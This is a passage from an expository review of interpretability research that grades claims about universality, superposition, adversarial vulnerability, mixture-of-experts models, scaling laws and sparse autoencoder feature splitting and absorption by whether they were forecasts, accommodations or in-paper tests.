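Earlier research also made the prediction less risky. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that people use spatial frequency to tell objects from their backgrounds, often seeing the region with finer detail as the object. A vision scientist who knew this might have expected brains to contain neurons sensitive to such contrasts, even without evidence from artificial networks. The prediction partly succeeded, which supports universality for one simple visual feature, but the result falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

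### Universality in other models

OpenAI trained its model CLIP on a different task, matching images with captions. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that CLIP's early layers contained many of the same features as other vision models, which he took as further evidence for universality. But he described much of what the team found elsewhere in CLIP as deeply different.

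In language models, the evidence counts heavily against a strong version of universality, in which the same individual neurons form in every network. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same text in the other models. However, Olah and colleagues had defined features as directions, and two networks could represent the same feature along directions that do not line up with single neurons. Networks might also share an algorithm without sharing neurons, a possibility researchers have studied in small networks trained on group operations.

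### From a neuron to a mistake

A description of neurons in CLIP also implied something about the model's behaviour. Its later layers contain multimodal neurons, which respond to the same subject in different forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes one that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Olah said researchers had previously seen such neurons only in humans.

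If a written word excites the same neurons as the thing it names, a misleading label might cause CLIP to misidentify an object. Goh and colleagues put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. This successful in-paper test was more demanding than finding more pictures that excite the same neuron, because it concerned the model's final output. It is weaker evidence for the account of the neurons, because anyone who knew that CLIP could read text in images might have predicted the same mistake without looking inside the model.

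## Superposition, from odd neurons to tested forecasts

Researchers found polysemantic neurons before they had superposition as an explanation for them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest report in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, which described "multifaceted" neurons that respond to many kinds of features. One neuron in the paper's supplementary material responded to unrelated things. A year later, Olah and others drew wider attention to such neurons and suggested that single neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network. Neuroscientists had found a related property in brains, called mixed selectivity.

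### Words with several meanings

The idea that a network might add several meanings together came from research on words. A word embedding is a vector that represents a word, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. An ambiguous word such as "tie" has only one vector, although it can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

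v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃)

They derived the weights from a mathematical model of how text is produced. If a word has two senses, and three-quarters of its occurrences use the first, the weights should be 0.75 and 0.25. They also found about 2,000 directions, which they called discourse atoms, and could approximate any word's vector by combining a few of them. Embeddings of this kind usually have a few hundred dimensions, so there are more atoms than dimensions.

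Arora and colleagues say they changed an earlier version of their model "to explain empirical findings regarding polysemy", so its fit with those findings is an accommodation. But they also tested the model on artificial ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new token throughout the text, and compared the new token's vector with the weighted sum of the original words' vectors. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With ten pairs, the average was about 0.9 for both embedding methods they tried. With 30,000 pairs, it fell to 0.75 for one and 0.77 for the other, so the sum is a good approximation that gets worse as more words become ambiguous.

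### Cars among the dogs

Olah and colleagues brought the word "superposition" to vision models in 2020. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of forming another dedicated car detector.

They proposed that the network saves neurons this way. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so a later layer can usually determine which of the two made a neuron fire. They also argued that the network had not simply failed to separate cars from dogs, since the earlier layer already had a neuron for cars alone. The argument is sensible, but they made it after seeing the neurons and did not test it on anything new, so superposition began as an accommodation when used to explain polysemantic neurons.

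The mathematics behind superposition was much older. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many nearly at right angles. In compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that grew quickly in the 2000s, researchers recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are zero. If at most k of the N numbers in the list are non-zero, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to k log(N/k). For 10 non-zero numbers among 10,000, that expression is about 69, so a modest multiple of 69 measurements is enough to recover all 10,000 numbers. Neuroscientists had also long discussed distributed codes, in which a pattern across many neurons represents each item.

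### A network whose features are known

Nobody knows all the features in a real network, so nobody could count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features. They acknowledged that superposition was not a new idea, but said that to their knowledge nobody had yet demonstrated it unambiguously in a neural network.

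Each input to their toy network is a list x of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n values into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to one feature. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products of these directions, so an entry off the diagonal measures how much two features overlap. The biases, b, raise or lower each output. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers choose:

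L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues gave the network five dimensions in which to represent 20 features of decreasing importance. Without the ReLU, it always represented only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As they made the features sparser, the network began to represent more than five, along overlapping directions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions.

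### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has three equally important features and two dimensions, and it places the features' directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. The directions have length 1, so any two of them have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. With the biases at zero, the first output is

x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

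and the other two have the same form. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the sums are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, and the network rebuilds the input perfectly.

If the second feature is also active, with a value of 0.6, the first output falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the second to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The ReLU cannot correct these errors because both sums are positive, and it leaves positive values unchanged. If all three features are active with equal values, they cancel and every output is zero.

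The network could instead give the first two features a dimension each and ignore the third. If p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active, ignoring the third feature gives an average loss of p/3, because the network makes an error whenever that feature is active. The 120-degree arrangement gives an average loss of 3p²/8 + p³/8, because errors arise only when at least two features are active at once. At p = 0.05 the losses are about 0.017 and 0.001, so superposition is far better, but at p = 1 they are 0.33 and 0.50, so it is worse. The losses are equal at a p of about 0.72. A trained network can also adjust its biases and use other arrangements, so the crossing point will differ, but the trade-off is the same.

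### Sharp changes and unexpected shapes

In their first results, Elhage and colleagues noticed that features seemed to switch abruptly between being ignored, sharing a dimension and having one to themselves. They examined this in the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. The network can store either feature by itself, or both by pointing them in opposite directions. They calculated the loss for each option and found that the curves cross, so the best choice changes suddenly as sparsity or importance varies. Networks they trained across the same range switched in much the same places.

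Researchers elsewhere soon qualified the result. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly, without biases, and found another solution in which both features point the same way. He also found that the best weights shift gradually in some regions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the map of best strategies was quite different with other activation functions.

The shapes of the solutions were a surprise. With 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

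Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the 120-degree example, each feature gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. As sparsity changed, the shares clustered at particular fractions rather than varying smoothly, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers afterwards connected these shapes to the Thomson problem, which concerns how points that repel one another spread out on a sphere. They called the structure almost "too elegant to be true" and thought it was probably in part a quirk of the toy model.

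Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI researchers all reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt that superposition occurs in these toy networks. The evidence that it occurs in real networks was weaker. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their best validation was the toy model's agreement with what researchers had already observed about polysemantic neurons. For instance, some toy neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, like neurons already described in language models. Because that agreement is another accommodation, stronger evidence had to come from consequences of the toy model that nobody had yet checked.

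### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong, often an image changed in ways a person would not notice. Overlapping features offer a way to do this. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output would be (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first feature could affect it. With superposition, they are roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. An attacker can change many other features a little, choosing the sign of each change so that the effects add up. With 100 overlaps of size 0.1, changing each feature by 0.05 moves the output by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

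Elhage and colleagues tested this in the toy network, limiting the attacks to a tenth of the average size of the input. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. One weakness of the test is that they calculated the attacks from the overlaps themselves, because standard attacks often failed on very sparse inputs. Gorton and Lewis later repeated the experiment with a more standard attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and found the same general trend. They also found an unexpected dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs.

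The 2022 paper then lists several facts about adversarial examples that "can be predicted from superposition". Adversarial examples should exist, and networks trained to resist them should perform worse, since they would have to give up some features. These networks should also be easier to interpret. An attack designed for one network might work on another if correlations between features lead both networks to arrange those features similarly.

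Researchers already knew all of these facts. Gorton and Lewis cite papers from 2014 and 2015 to show that adversarial examples exist, and from 2015 and 2017 to show that they transfer between networks. They cite 2019 versions of papers on the drawbacks of robustness and on the greater interpretability of robust networks. "Predicted" here means only that the facts follow from the theory. They are weak evidence for superposition, because rival theories of adversarial examples account for many of them too.

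### Robust networks and superposition

A more demanding consequence was that training a network to resist attacks should reduce its superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly in the toy network. Training on attacked inputs did reduce superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80 per cent as large as the input, which they considered unreasonably large.

Gorton and Lewis, at the interpretability company Goodfire, ran a more systematic version of the experiment on toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, the networks stored fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. Gorton and Lewis believed they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition, although the brief experiment in the 2022 paper had already suggested it. Robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their remaining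 superposition, which the theory did not explain.

They also tested ResNet18, a real image classifier, using versions that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. ResNet18's features are unknown, so they could not measure its superposition directly. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, and assumed that activations with more superposition are harder to rebuild. The more robust the classifier, the better the autoencoders rebuilt its activations.

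Gorton and Lewis argue that, by Popper's standard, the hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if someone later thinks of another explanation. It deserves some credit, especially because the prediction that robustness reduces superposition had been published three years earlier. But people already knew that robust classifiers had more interpretable features, which made the result less surprising. The result also has at least one other plausible explanation. If robust training makes activations vary along fewer dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct them more easily even if the features are packed as tightly as before.

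They also predicted that in ResNet18, attacked images would activate more features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack that works in many small steps raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, as predicted, but a simpler, one-step attack raised it only to 128.

### Which features a robust network drops

An influential 2019 theory divides features into robust ones, which survive small perturbations, and non-robust ones, which are useful on clean data but easy to disrupt. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi suggested that adversarial training makes a network stop using the non-robust features, leaving it with fewer features to pack.

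To test this, he gave a toy network 100 features, 30 of which he designated as robust and 70 as non-robust. The trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training dropped none.

The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made it likely. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, and allowed attacks up to a tenth of the average input size. At the highest sparsity, about three robust features are active at a time, each with a value of nearly 6, so an attack can be as large as roughly 1. Non-robust features never exceed 0.2, so an attack could outweigh any of them. He also chose the range of sparsity because the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features there. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, and Elimadi names real networks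 as the next step.

### Why attacks transfer

The suggestion about transfer was the vaguest item on the 2022 list, but it implied something beyond the known facts. If shared arrangements of features explain transfer, attacks should transfer well between networks with similar arrangements and poorly between others.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on small networks that had to identify the class with the most evidence in its favour. A narrow layer forced the classes to share dimensions. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data pushed all the networks towards the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred. In an intermediate case,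 33 per cent did. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in networks this simple.

They also derived the most effective attack from the directions of the classes, and the attacks found by a standard algorithm matched it closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. A close match was almost guaranteed, though, because their main toy network was linear. The standard algorithm follows the slope of the loss, which in a linear network depends on the same class directions as the derived attack. They ran a better test by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, so that the classes no longer shared dimensions. None of 1,000 attempted attacks then succeeded.

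Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely. With ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional networks were also less accurate, classifying 59 per cent of images correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the ten-dimensional networks.

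So the theory works best in networks that the researchers deliberately forced to use fewer dimensions. They did this with a narrow layer, and got a similar effect without one by using strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With the weakest penalty, the correlation was only 0.14. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and they present it as a complement to other explanations. How much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary networks is unknown.

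### Mixture-of-experts models

The clearest forecast in the 2022 paper was about mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In an ordinary, or dense, network, every neuron runs on every token, whether or not its feature is present, so packing several features into one neuron saves computation. An MoE model achieves much of this saving in another way, since neurons for German need not run on French text. Elhage and colleagues concluded that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition".

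In the same passage they suggested that superposition might explain why mixture-of-experts models had not proved more effective. That explanation has held up poorly, because the disappointing results it accounted for turned out to be temporary. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes these models as the dominant choice for scaling language models. The forecast they made in that passage could still be tested.

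*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the forecast in toy networks. It compared a dense network with 20 dimensions to three networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and that figure fell as the number of experts rose, so the forecast was right in this setting.

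The dense network also rebuilt its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues still suggest that such models could become more interpretable without losing performance, but their toy results only partly support this. They also looked for the sudden switches between strategies that Elhage and colleagues had found in dense networks in 2022. With more than one expert, these switches largely gave way to more gradual changes. Elhage and colleagues had taken the sharp transitions as a reason to hope that every model might have a regime with no superposition, and this result weakens that hope.

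Herbst and colleagues studied the question in 12 real language models. They trained probes to recognise 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, and let each probe use only a limited number of neurons. If a probe does well with a single neuron, that neuron follows the concept closely. Probes consistently did better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones, and the gap was largest when they could use only one neuron. They did better on OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters for each token, than on a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. They also tended to do better on models that sent each token to a smaller fraction of their experts.

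We would expect this result if the forecast is true, but the method favoured the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and any expert, and a model with many experts in every layer offers many more chances to find a good one. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. In addition, they measured polysemantic neurons, not superposition itself. The forecast has passed a direct test in toy models, but the test it passed in real models was indirect and favoured it.

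### Scaling laws

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used superposition to explain why language models' loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as the models get bigger. Researchers had measured such curves by 2020, but had no agreed explanation for them.

In a toy model with weak superposition, only the most common features get their own directions, so how the loss falls with size depends on how common each feature is. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from their overlaps. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m. That is 0.01 in 100 dimensions and 0.005 in 200, so doubling the model's width halves the interference. Liu and colleagues found that the loss in their toy model was also inversely proportional to width, for a wide range of feature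 frequencies.

They then examined four families of openly available language models and reported strong superposition and a quantitative match to the toy model. The curves were known beforehand, so explaining their general form is an accommodation. Checking the overlaps in real models was a test the theory could have failed. But loss might fall in proportion to width for other reasons, so the match alone does not establish that superposition is the cause.

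### Other sources of polysemantic neurons

In 2023, Lecomte and colleagues offered another possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. They argued that these neurons can appear even in a network with more than enough neurons for all its features. Training begins from random weights, so two unrelated features may happen to start out on the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the connection. This does not rule out superposition, since both processes could occur in the same network.

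An experiment with toy models somewhat supports the idea that the course of training matters. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer described a way to initialise and train these models so that each neuron represented a single feature. They suggested that, at least in some cases, this may not reduce performance.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) points out an even simpler possibility, that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition because the features do not line up with them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, because 0.8 × −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the features do not interfere. Yet both neurons change with both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition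 by overlapping directions and the ability to read the features back, without reference to neurons.

Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that common measures fail to distinguish unrelated concepts from different meanings of the same word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money would seem to respond to two concepts, but it may only be detecting the word.

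These alternatives weaken the original evidence for superposition, because a polysemantic neuron could have more than one cause. Comparing the number of outputs with the number of dimensions gives better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues note that ResNet18 chooses among 1,000 classes from a layer with 512 dimensions, and that the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 dimensions. The directions for all these outputs cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap, at least in the final layers of such models.

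### How the claims grade

The forecasts about robust networks and mixture-of-experts models deserve more weight than the other successes, because both were public years before other groups tested them in real networks. But those groups knew what result the theory predicted, and Gorton and Lewis thank Olah, one of the 2022 researchers, for discussions that contributed to their work. The idea that sharp transitions extend to every model was only a tentative suggestion, so its failure counts for less than a firm prediction's would.

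| Claim | Grade | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of its senses | In-paper test | Largely successful, with a looser match when many words are ambiguous |
| Networks mix cars with dogs in order to save neurons | Accommodation | Plausible, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes |
| A toy network stores more features than it has dimensions when they are sparse | In-paper test | Successful, and several groups reproduced it |
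| Features form triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes | Unforeseen finding | Solid in toy networks, uncertain elsewhere |
| Superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack | In-paper test | Successful in toy networks; its share of the blame in ordinary ones is unknown |
| Adversarial examples exist and transfer, and robust networks are less accurate but easier to interpret | Accommodation | All known by 2019 |
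| Training against attacks reduces superposition | In-paper test in 2022, then a forecast for real networks | Successful in toy networks; indirect support from one image classifier |
| Attacks transfer when networks arrange their features alike | Forecast, loosely worded | Successful in small networks |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Forecast | Successful in toy networks; indirect support from 12 language models |
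| Every model may have sharp transitions and a regime free of superposition | Failed forecast, in part | The transitions became gradual in toy mixture-of-experts models |
| Superposition explains why loss falls as models grow | Accommodation, with an in-paper test on real models | Good quantitative match, but other causes remain possible |

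## Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

If real networks use superposition, researchers need a way to recover the separate features. In their 2022 toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could build models without superposition, work out afterwards which directions an ordinary model's features use, or combine the two. The second approach is a standard problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning. The aim is to find a long list of directions, the dictionary, such that every activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them.

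This was more a proposal than a prediction. Elhage and colleagues thought every approach would work on toy models but looked very difficult for large language models. Arora and colleagues had already used dictionary learning in 2016 to find their discourse atoms.

They were more hopeful about removing superposition during training, and wrote that in real networks "we expect it can be done". A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this had not worked as they had hoped. They trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

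"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a toy model to explain why training can produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore produces the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower. Anthropic's researchers turned to dictionary learning instead of trying to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature.

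### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, usually much longer than x, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the activation vector with one set of weights for each feature, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and the decoder adds up these directions in the proportions given by f. Training minimises

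L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two.

The three features that shared two dimensions at 120 degrees illustrate what the penalty does. When only the first feature is active, at 0.8, an encoder that uses the three directions as its weights gives the correct activations of 0.8, 0 and 0, as the toy network did. But the three directions sum to zero, so activations of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 would rebuild the same vector. The penalty rules out the second set because its activations add up to 1.4 instead of 0.8.

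The penalty also makes SAE activations too low. If the right value is 2 and λ is 1, an activation of 2 gives a loss of 2, while an activation of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.5² + 1.5 = 1.75. Some later designs avoid this, such as the TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

### The first tests

In December 2022, three months after the toy-model paper, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described a test on artificial data. The researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. They measured recovery by finding the direction in the SAE's dictionary closest to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities. With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all the features, even when its dictionary was up to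 eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought an SAE might rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions.

They then looked for signs that would reveal the right dictionary size in a real network, where nobody knows the true features. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but has "only one way to be right", so two large enough dictionaries should mostly agree. They also expected a dictionary that was too large to contain dead features, which never fire. On the artificial data, both signs pointed to the right size. On a six-layer language model, even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features.

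The expectation that real activations would resemble the artificial ones therefore failed. One of the researchers later wrote that he strongly suspected they had not trained the SAEs for long enough, which may explain the failure. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate that a model with 256 dimensions held more than 100,000 features, because many readers had taken it too seriously.

Two groups published fuller tests on language models in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small open models. Their main dictionary had twice as many features as the residual stream had dimensions. They scored features with the method that Bills and colleagues had used for neurons. Each feature's score was the correlation between its actual activations on other text and the activations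 a language model predicted from GPT-4's description of the feature.

In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, or the directions that two older statistical methods found. But by layer 4 one of the older methods scored about as well, and in the final layer SAE features scored hardly better than the alternatives. Many scores were also low in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

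Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of the researchers scored features and neurons out of 14 without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about what it represented, and the median feature scored 12.

In another test, Anthropic's model Claude used the description of a feature or neuron to judge which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test was more demanding because the SAE had learned only from activations, not from their effect on the output.

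### One feature becomes three

The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. One of the three features fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken and colleagues wrote that such features "are not what we expected to find".

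The researchers' earlier expectations are less well documented. "Towards Monosemanticity" says they had pictured features as separate directions that push one another apart until they are roughly evenly spaced. This account was written after they saw splitting, although it fits the regular triangles and pentagons of 2022. The paper also gives as one reason for studying a one-layer model that a small dictionary might cover all its "true features". Conjecture's search for the right dictionary size is better evidence that researchers expected such a size to exist, because it was published ten months before anyone reported splitting.

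Bricken and colleagues conjectured afterwards that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of true features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary merges the members of a cluster. This is geometrically plausible. Suppose two features never fire together and their directions are 30 degrees apart. The direction halfway between them is 15 degrees from each and captures cos² 15°, or 93 per cent, of either one's squared length. If the features were at right angles, the halfway direction would capture only half. A small dictionary therefore loses little by merging close neighbours, and a larger one can capture the remaining 7 per cent by splitting them.

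If the conjecture is right, researchers need not worry much about finding the correct number of features, because a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one. Splitting should also stop once the dictionary contains every true feature, but the conjecture does not specify the dictionary size at which this should happen. A defender can therefore say that the dictionary is still too small, however long the splitting continues.

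### What the 2022 results implied

Elhage and colleagues had already studied features that tend to occur together. Their toy network represented such features at right angles when it had enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, it placed them side by side, and with fewer still, it merged them, so that two features a and b became the single feature (a + b)/√2. The side-by-side features look like the clusters found in 2023, and the merged ones look like the broad features in small dictionaries.

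The resemblance is weaker than it looks. The 2022 toy network merged features because it had too few dimensions, whereas an SAE merges them because its dictionary has too few entries, even if the network it is trained on represents them separately. The toy network also gave similar directions to features that fired together. When features never occurred together, it tended to give them directions that point away from each other. The base64 features for letters and digits mostly fire on different tokens, so someone applying the 2022 results to them would probably have predicted the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues found.

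*Towards Monosemanticity* suggests that features cluster mainly because those with similar effects on the output have similar directions, which was not true in the toy model. For example, both base64 features make more base64 text likely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) thus contained part of an explanation for splitting, but it did not imply the result.

### Absorption

In an online post, Demian Till defended a rival explanation of splitting, in which the true features are simple ones, such as "the" and "physics", and the SAE combines them into compounds like "the in physics" to reduce its sparsity penalty. On this view, a larger dictionary adds more combinations rather than revealing finer features of the network.

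A small example shows why a sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network uses a direction g for words that begin with S and a perpendicular direction s for the word "short". Its activation is g for most S-words and g + s for "short". An SAE with the features g and s rebuilds "short" with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with the features g and (g + s)/√2 rebuilds "short" exactly from the second feature alone, with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Its encoder can keep the g feature at zero on "short" by subtracting the s part, since ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

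Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which is the one with the compound feature. A researcher who sees the g feature fire on many words beginning with S will label it accordingly, but it will not fire on "short" because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

Chanin and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in SAEs trained on language models by studying features for the first letters of words. The reasoning behind it was older. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues warned that their penalty might be making the SAE too sparse and so producing compound features, although they thought the network itself probably used some of these. By March 2024, other researchers had demonstrated compound features in toy models.

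Bricken and colleagues had also seen what looks like an early case. Their Arabic script feature did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. At the time, they described this as features working together to represent Arabic script.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption, based on this explanation of its cause. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained several nested dictionaries at once and required each to reconstruct the activations on its own. If the smallest dictionary has a feature for words beginning with S but none for "short", the general feature has to activate on "short" too, because no specific feature can replace it there. Reconstruction was slightly worse, but absorption fell, which supports the explanation.

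### No standard set of features

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of an ideal dictionary more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They defined canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. When they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, some added information that the smaller SAEs lacked, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it broke many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein divided into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".

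Both explanations of splitting may be partly right, since the missing information fits the idea that small dictionaries are coarse summaries and the divided features fit the idea that large dictionaries contain compounds. But the second SAE does not settle which parts are basic, because it also has a particular dictionary size and is trained to be sparse. The evidence has gone against Conjecture's assumption that there is only one correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) even found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features.

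Bricken and colleagues also raised the possibility that some features are continuous curves or surfaces rather than single directions. Suppose a network represents the hour of the day as a point on a circle, and an SAE approximates each point using the nearest of N evenly spaced directions. The largest squared error, as a share of the point's squared length, is sin²(180°/N). That is 50 per cent for 4 directions, 15 per cent for 8, 4 per cent for 16 and 1 per cent for 32. Adding directions keeps reducing the error, so the feature keeps splitting as the dictionary grows, even though the network has only one circle.

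They suggested this in 2023 as a possible reason for splitting they had already seen, so as an explanation of splitting it is an accommodation. It also implied that researchers might find such curves, and researchers have since found that some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Nobody has established how much of the splitting in ordinary SAEs comes from curves, how much from compounds and how much from true features packed closely together.

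### SAEs on untrained networks

Researchers have often taken the success of SAEs as evidence for superposition. If networks store many sparse features along overlapping directions, a method that looks for such directions should find something interpretable, and SAEs do. One can test how strong this evidence is by training SAEs on the activations of an untrained network.

Bricken and colleagues tried this in 2023 by randomly shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The SAE trained on the shuffled model had many features for single words and others they could not interpret. They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

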